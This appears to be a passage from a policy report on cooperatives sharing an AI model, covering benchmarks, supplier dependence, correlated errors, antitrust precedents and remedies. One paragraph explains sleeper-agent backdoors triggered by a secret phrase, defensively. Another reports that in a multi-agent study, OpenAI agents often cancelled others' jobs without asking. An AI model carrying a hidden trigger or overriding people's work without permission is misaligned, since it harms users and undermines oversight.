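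OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared published results and found that GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT on most of the financial tasks, without special training in finance. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 was right more than two-thirds of the time and BloombergGPT 43% of the time. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people and companies in a text.

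Medical models have often disappointed in the same way. In 2025, Felix Dorfner and colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* that medical versions of open models were usually no better than general models. On case puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a medical model with 8 billion parameters got 30% right, compared with 64% for a general Llama model of the same size. At 70 billion parameters, the two kinds performed about equally on a similar set of cases. Small models seem to lose more of their earlier abilities in fine-tuning.

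Late in 2025, Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues gave 1,000 medical test items to two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate's Expert AI, and to general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The general models scored higher. But these were benchmark questions, and doctors may value a product that shows where each answer came from.

In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three legal research products with ChatGPT. All four had similar overall scores, between 74% and 78%, while the human lawyers scored 69%. The legal products were better at citing suitable sources, probably because they could search legal databases. A cooperative of law firms could give a general model the same kind of access without training a model.

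The best evidence for specialised models comes from tasks that appear little in general models' training data. Lavender Jiang and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, trained a family of models partly on 80 billion tokens of the group's own patient records. They then fine-tuned the models to predict, for example, which patients would return within 30 days and which claims an insurer would refuse. A version with 1 billion parameters beat general models up to 70 times its size, even after the researchers fine-tuned those models for the same tasks.

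These results are fairly consistent. General models are already trained on textbooks, so a cooperative gains little by training on them again. It gains more from data those models lack, such as a hospital's records of which patients were readmitted and why. Members should therefore specialise a model when the answers depend on their own records, and otherwise start from the best general model they can get. They should repeat the comparison regularly, because all the general models in these tests are now old.

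By that standard, GPT-NL has a weak case on language alone. ChatGPT and its rivals already have a good command of Dutch, although they sometimes miss the cultural context (Ledoux-Beaugrand, *Les chatbots parlent-ils vraiment néerlandais ?*, 2026). The project's developers told Privacy First (*GPT-NL*, 2026) that they don't mean to compete with the largest models and are aiming at organisations that want control over their data. Any open-weight model on those organisations' own servers would also give them that control, but it wouldn't give them certainty about where the training text came from. A court, a publisher or a national library may accept a weaker model to get that certainty, but most credit unions probably won't.

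### Suppliers the members can't vote out

A cooperative that builds on free open-weight models depends on the companies that release them, and most of the leading companies are Chinese. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the key open-weight releases by year. Its entries from February to August 2026 are three GLM models from Zhipu and Kimi K3 from Moonshot, both Chinese companies.

These companies publish their models because it currently suits them, and they could stop with the next version. Meta built much of its reputation in AI on giving models away, but in July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released in future. Governments could also interfere. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was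 the shortage of chips, not money. In the summer of 2026, according to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

Nobody can take back a model that the cooperative has already downloaded, provided the cooperative keeps copies in more than one place, along with the licence and the software needed to run them.

But the copy would go out of date, as BLOOM did. If all open-weight releases stopped for a year and closed models kept improving at the same pace, a model that is now three months behind would be fifteen months behind. A regulator could also bar banks or hospitals from using a Chinese model, even one running on their own machines with no connection to China.

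A developer could also train a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. Researchers call such a model a sleeper agent, and ordinary tests are unlikely to expose it. GPT-NL tells customers in its slides that they are certain to be protected against sleeper agents. That claim is too strong, because someone could plant harmful text even in a carefully chosen collection of training text. Still, a developer that knows its sources has a better chance of keeping harmful text out. A cooperative's members could limit the damage by restricting what their assistant can do. For example, an assistant that can explain a payment holiday but can't move money is much less dangerous if it goes wrong.

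Ergo is an alternative to the Chinese models, but it lags about three months behind them. Another is Prelude, which the European group OpenEuroLLM released in December 2026 with its weights, training code, logs and much of its data (WATTBA, *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt*, 2026). Prelude has 9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Ergo, so it suits narrow tasks better than open-ended advice.

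A cooperative could keep a second model ready by fine-tuning Ergo or Prelude once a year on the same examples it uses for Kimi and running the same tests. On the earlier assumptions, the computing would cost at most about €12,000, plus staff time. If the first supplier stopped publishing or a regulator objected, members could switch within weeks and would already know which answers would get worse.

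Chips are harder to replace. GPT-NL's developers used no other company's models, but they trained theirs on chips from NVIDIA, an American company, and wrote much of their software with PyTorch. DATEV couldn't avoid foreign chips either. If members buy chips instead of renting them, the seller can't easily take them back, but the members will still have to find a willing supplier when the chips wear out.

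## Would one shared model concentrate errors and market power?

If a thousand credit unions adopt the same cooperative model, they also adopt its mistakes. Suppose five lenders each wrongly turn down 10% of the applicants who would have repaid. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a given applicant who would have repaid is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model, the chance is one in ten, because they all reject the same people.

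No lender would see the difference in its own figures, because each still rejects 10% of good applicants. Someone would have to follow applicants from one lender to the next to find the people who can't borrow anywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a measure of this overlap, which divides the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A score of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and the five lenders with one model would score 10,000.

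In experiments on loan records and US census data, models trained on the same examples usually shared more errors than models trained on separate ones, although they were about equally accurate. In the census data, the overlap in errors was much greater for individuals than for racial groups, so a fair-lending test that compares groups could miss a person for whom every model is wrong.

Sharing a base model had mixed effects on how much models' mistakes overlapped. Mistakes overlapped less among image models with a shared base than among those trained from scratch, which surprised the researchers. Among language models, mistakes overlapped most when developers left the shared model unchanged and added a thin layer on top, and less when they fine-tuned all of it. These were small models from 2021 or earlier, so the results are only a hint that credit unions which fine-tune their own copies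 would differ more in their mistakes.

### Better rankings, worse hires

A shared model can do harm even when it is more accurate than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for two firms that each hire one person. In an invented example, two hospitals each want a surgeon, and one of the three applicants is outstanding. Each hospital can rely on its own panel of doctors or on a shared model.

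| | Each hospital's own panel | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the best applicant first | 67% | 80% |
| Ranks her second | 17% | 10% |
| Ranks her third | 17% | 10% |
| One of the two hospitals hires her | 92% | 90% |

With the shared model, both hospitals choose in order from the same ranked list, so they both miss her whenever she ranks third. With separate panels, the first hospital to choose misses her one time in three. When that happens, the second hospital's panel makes a new comparison between her and the one remaining rival, and misses her one time in four. Both hospitals therefore miss her only about 8% of the time.

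Each hospital would still do better by choosing the model, whatever the other did, so both choose it and both end up slightly worse off. The loss disappears if the model ranks the best applicant first more than about 83% of the time. Members of a cooperative could also avoid it by agreeing that some will keep their own panels, which separate customers of a vendor could not easily arrange.

### Jobs and loans

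*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells the story of Kyle Behm, an American job-seeker. One firm after another rejected him, and he learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. But Hedden and Raghavan, one of whom also co-wrote the 2021 paper, doubt that monoculture leaves more people without work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without however many models the employers use, though the choice of models affects which ten.

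They accept that the answer changes if everyone above a fixed score succeeds. In that case, more people succeed when the models differ. Loans are closer to this case than jobs are, because a bank that approves one applicant can usually approve another. Lenders therefore have more reason than employers to worry about applicants whom everyone rejects.

Variety among lenders can also lead to more bad loans, and a borrower who can't repay may be better off being refused. Suppose each of the five lenders also wrongly accepts 10% of the applicants who can't afford a loan. If the mistakes are independent, such an applicant has a 41% chance of being accepted by at least one lender. With one shared model, the chance is 10%.

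Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix in one model than in many. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. However, even a small overall loss can fall entirely on a few people.

### Vendor models already fail together

The calculation with five independent lenders makes the present arrangement look better than it is, because models from different vendors make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, given to 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared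 with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often, but so did accurate models in general. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no link between the two. All these models are now old, and if the pattern has continued, today's more accurate models may share even more of their mistakes.

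Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. With a single model, 75% would necessarily get none, because every employer would pick the same quarter. Some of the excluded applicants were probably unsuitable, so not all of these exclusions are mistakes.

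Sharing one model also had advantages in the simulation. When each employer could hire only one person, applicants who got a job were more likely to get one they wanted. Applying widely also mattered less, which helps people with little time to apply. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find work as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random. The employers did best with the newest models because these were more accurate, even though they overlapped more than a random selection.

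A realistic comparison for the five lenders assumes that their errors partly overlap. In the table, each lender still rejects 10% of good applicants, and the middle row assumes that every leading model wrongly rejects the same 6%.

| What the five lenders use | Good applicants whom all five reject |
|---|---|
| Five models with independent mistakes | 0.001% |
| Five vendor models with many mistakes in common | 6% |
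| One shared model | 10% |

Whether a cooperative concentrates errors further depends on which models its members used before. If they had chosen five different vendors, moving to one model raises the figure from 6% to 10%. If they had all rented the same vendor's model, the figure stays at 10%. The cooperative may even help in that case, because someone the lenders' model misjudges is less likely to be assessed by the same model when she applies for a flat or a job. A cooperative that fine-tunes an open-weight model probably inherits many of that model's mistakes and adds some from its members' training examples.

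### One agent for everyone

Sharing can also prevent failures that occur when many agents act separately. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, ran simulations in which several people wanted more of something than was available. In one, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, and fitting each of them in meant moving somebody's routine appointment. The researchers compared a single agent that served everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could send messages. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as a share of the best possible outcome:

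| What people had to share | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Time before a software release | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar, when facts about patients arrived over several calls | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth setting, where groups ordered food or booked trips, the single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the team did. In larger groups, many team members did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5 and the computing budget, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. OpenAI agents often cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without asking.

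Better rules closed some of the gaps. When the researchers told the clinic agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on what relatives reported, and book before ending the call, the Opus 5 teams succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 84% for the single agent. A team lead helped with the computing budget but not with the group orders, where the best remedy was to stop an agent from placing the order until it had read its messages.

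All the agents in a team ran on the same model and still interfered with one another, so this is not an argument for shared ownership. Thirty hospitals could own one model together and still have thirty agents competing for the same ambulances. Having one agent with access to everyone's requests did help, but a vendor could supply that as easily as a cooperative. A cooperative's advantage might be that members would trust it with that information.

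That kind of coordination may be illegal among competitors. An agent that knew every bank's plans and set the loan rates that were best for the banks as a group would be running a cartel.

### Keeping competitors out

The leading American case on cooperatives that exclude competitors is *Associated Press v. United States*. In the 1940s the Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that shared their news reports. Under its by-laws, a newspaper that competed with no member could join easily, but if a member objected to a local rival, the rival needed a majority vote and might have to pay hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Chicago Sun, a new paper, failed to get in because the Chicago Tribune was already a member.

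In 1945 the Supreme Court held that these by-laws broke antitrust law, even though the Sun could buy news from other agencies. The Associated Press could remain a cooperative and choose its members, but it could no longer treat applicants worse for competing with existing members. The French post office had a similar complaint against Swift half a century later.

The court was more lenient in 1985, in a case about a buying cooperative of office-supply shops that had expelled a member without a hearing. It ruled that an expulsion isn't automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or controls something that competitors need. By that standard, three credit unions could probably turn away a fourth, because it could easily rent a model elsewhere. A cooperative that held the claims history of nearly every insurer in a country would have much less freedom to refuse a new insurer.

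### Data and prices

A shared model can also help competitors learn one another's secrets or charge the same prices, whether or not they own it. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used private data from competing landlords and discouraged them from cutting rents. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) describes the case as among the first to accuse companies of coordinating with competitors through software.

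The department proposed a settlement in November 2025, under which a court-appointed monitor would watch RealPage for three years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires RealPage to End the Sharing of Competitively Sensitive Information* lists the terms. They are the best available guide to what American enforcers would want from a model that competitors share:

- The software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent.
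- RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limit price cuts or align competitors' prices.
- RealPage may not discuss pricing strategies, or trends drawn from private data, at its meetings with landlords.

Some of the litigation continues. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in a class action by renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling companies deny wrongdoing (the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). Several states say that the Justice Department's deal with RealPage does not end their own claims (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage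 Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). The District of Columbia's case was due to go to trial in March 2027, but a judge has cancelled that date (Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). Because many of the companies settled, courts have had less chance to decide which uses of shared software break the law.

RealPage was a vendor, so renting a model does not protect competitors from this kind of case. Owning one together may increase the risk. Landlords who each buy the same software can say they never made an agreement with one another, whereas members of a cooperative have signed one and send directors to the same board.

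The three credit unions' hardship rule is probably safe, because it requires the assistant to mention whatever relief each credit union already offers. If the board had also fixed how many payments a borrower may postpone, or the fee for doing so, it would have set terms on which the three compete.

Federated learning does not remove the problem either, because the finished model could still tell one bank what another is likely to charge.

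### What the authorities say now

American companies have little official guidance on working with competitors. In guidelines published in 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said they would rarely challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, unless it did something plainly illegal such as fixing prices. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), were working on an update in July 2026.

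For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce later asked antitrust experts whether AI companies need special protection to cooperate on safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted clearer guidance. Their answers concern companies that make models, but a hospital cooperative also lacks clear guidance. It can ask the Justice Department to state in a letter whether it would challenge the cooperative's plan. It may also be able to register as a research or production venture, which would limit the damages it owed if it lost a private lawsuit.

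The European Commission's guidelines, revised in 2023, generally treat an exchange of future prices between competitors as a restriction of competition, even without proof that prices rose. Under the guidelines, competitors can also break the law through a shared algorithm that uses their sensitive data. Joint research by competitors with a combined market share of up to 25% is normally exempt if it meets certain conditions, such as giving every participant access to the results. Joint purchasing is unlikely to cause concern if the combined share is below 15%.

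A cooperative for a whole sector would exceed all these thresholds. It could still be legal, but its members would have to show that the benefits outweigh the harm to competition and that customers get a fair share of those benefits.

### The Dutch banks' joint monitor

Laws other than competition law can also stop a shared system. In July 2020, the five largest Dutch banks set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to look for money laundering, as ACAMS's *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* (2020) reported. Each bank sees only part of the chain of transactions, as with the payment fraud that Swift tried to detect. The banks would therefore send encrypted records to TMNL, which would link them and report suspicious patterns to the banks concerned. The banks would not see one another's records, according to Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020).

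TMNL was still growing in November 2023, when it opened to more banks (AML Intelligence, 2023). Three months later, a Dutch newspaper revealed that it could not continue in its existing form because it conflicted with a new EU regulation on money laundering (Mondaq, *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*). In July 2024, the banks decided to wind it down, which surprised others in the field (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*).

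The regulation lets banks share data for joint monitoring, but only for part of their transactions, essentially those of higher-risk customers (Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan*). TMNL was designed to search much more widely, since a pattern across banks may be the first sign that a customer is risky. In 2022, the Dutch data protection authority had already objected to a bill that would have let banks jointly monitor everyone's payments, which it called mass surveillance.

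The new rules apply from 10 July 2027, according to the Dutch central bank's *European AML/CFT framework*. A narrower successor to TMNL may be possible. The consultancy Projective Group counts TMNL as a failure but thinks the European package leaves banks more room to share data than Dutch law did (*EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert*, 2025). The five banks had the money, the staff and a purpose that governments supported, but they still had to close the system within about four years of founding it. A hospital cooperative should find out which records it may lawfully pool before it pays engineers to build a model around them.

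### Remedies and what they cost

Open membership is the simplest protection for outsiders, but it encourages free riding, and each new member makes more of the sector dependent on the same model. A joining fee based on past costs would reduce free riding, provided it isn't so high that it keeps small competitors out.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman and the philosopher Kathleen Creel, whom Hedden and Raghavan quote, have proposed a more drastic way to address concentrated errors by banning any one company's algorithm from dominating a whole sector of hiring or lending. Two cooperatives of 500 credit unions each would come closer to complying than one of 1,000, but each cooperative would have half as many members to share its fixed costs.

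Using several base models would reduce mistakes as well as overlap. If the five lenders ran three models and followed the majority, they would wrongly reject about 6.5% of good applicants under the earlier table's assumptions, down from 10% with one model. Most of the remaining mistakes would be ones that all three models make, which a vote can't correct. Members should therefore choose models by testing how often they fail together, since models with different brand names can still make the same mistakes.

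Three models also cost about three times as much to run. For a cooperative that rents chips, the €420,000 a year in the earlier budget would become €1.26 million. A cooperative that buys computing by the token might pay €12,000 instead of €4,000, and would probably spend more on fine-tuning and testing the extra models.

Members can also make their copies differ, for example through their own settings or extra training on local records. Even trivial differences may help when agents compete for a shared resource. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running on one model completed 6 of 8 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. A second model improved similarly, but a third made the same choice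 in every condition. However, a random number would be a poor reason to refuse someone a loan, and every real difference between copies creates another version to test.

A cheaper safeguard is to have loan officers review a random sample of rejected applications. If each of the five lenders reviewed a fifth of its rejections, a good applicant rejected by all five would have a 67% chance of reaching a loan officer at at least one of them. A lender that rejects 2,000 people a year would have to review 400 files. The officers would need to judge each file without seeing the model's decision, because otherwise they may simply agree with it.

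An outside auditor could find the applicants whom every member rejects by sending the same 1,000 invented applications to each member and to several vendors' models, then calculating Bommasani and colleagues' score. This would not require real customers' records. Members would pay for the audit, perhaps from the €250,000 budgeted earlier for testing and security. They would also have to let the auditor publish bad results, because rejected applicants have no vote they could use to demand them.

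A ban on pricing uses would deal with the most serious legal danger. The cooperative's model could estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, as a credit bureau does, while each lender decided alone what to charge. Members would give up a profitable feature, and the ban would need to cover indirect routes, such as a clerk asking the assistant what other credit unions charge for car loans. The ban should cover only prices and similar commercial secrets. A rule that all shared data must be at least a year old would suit rents or loan rates but make a fraud detector almost useless, because criminals change their methods much faster.
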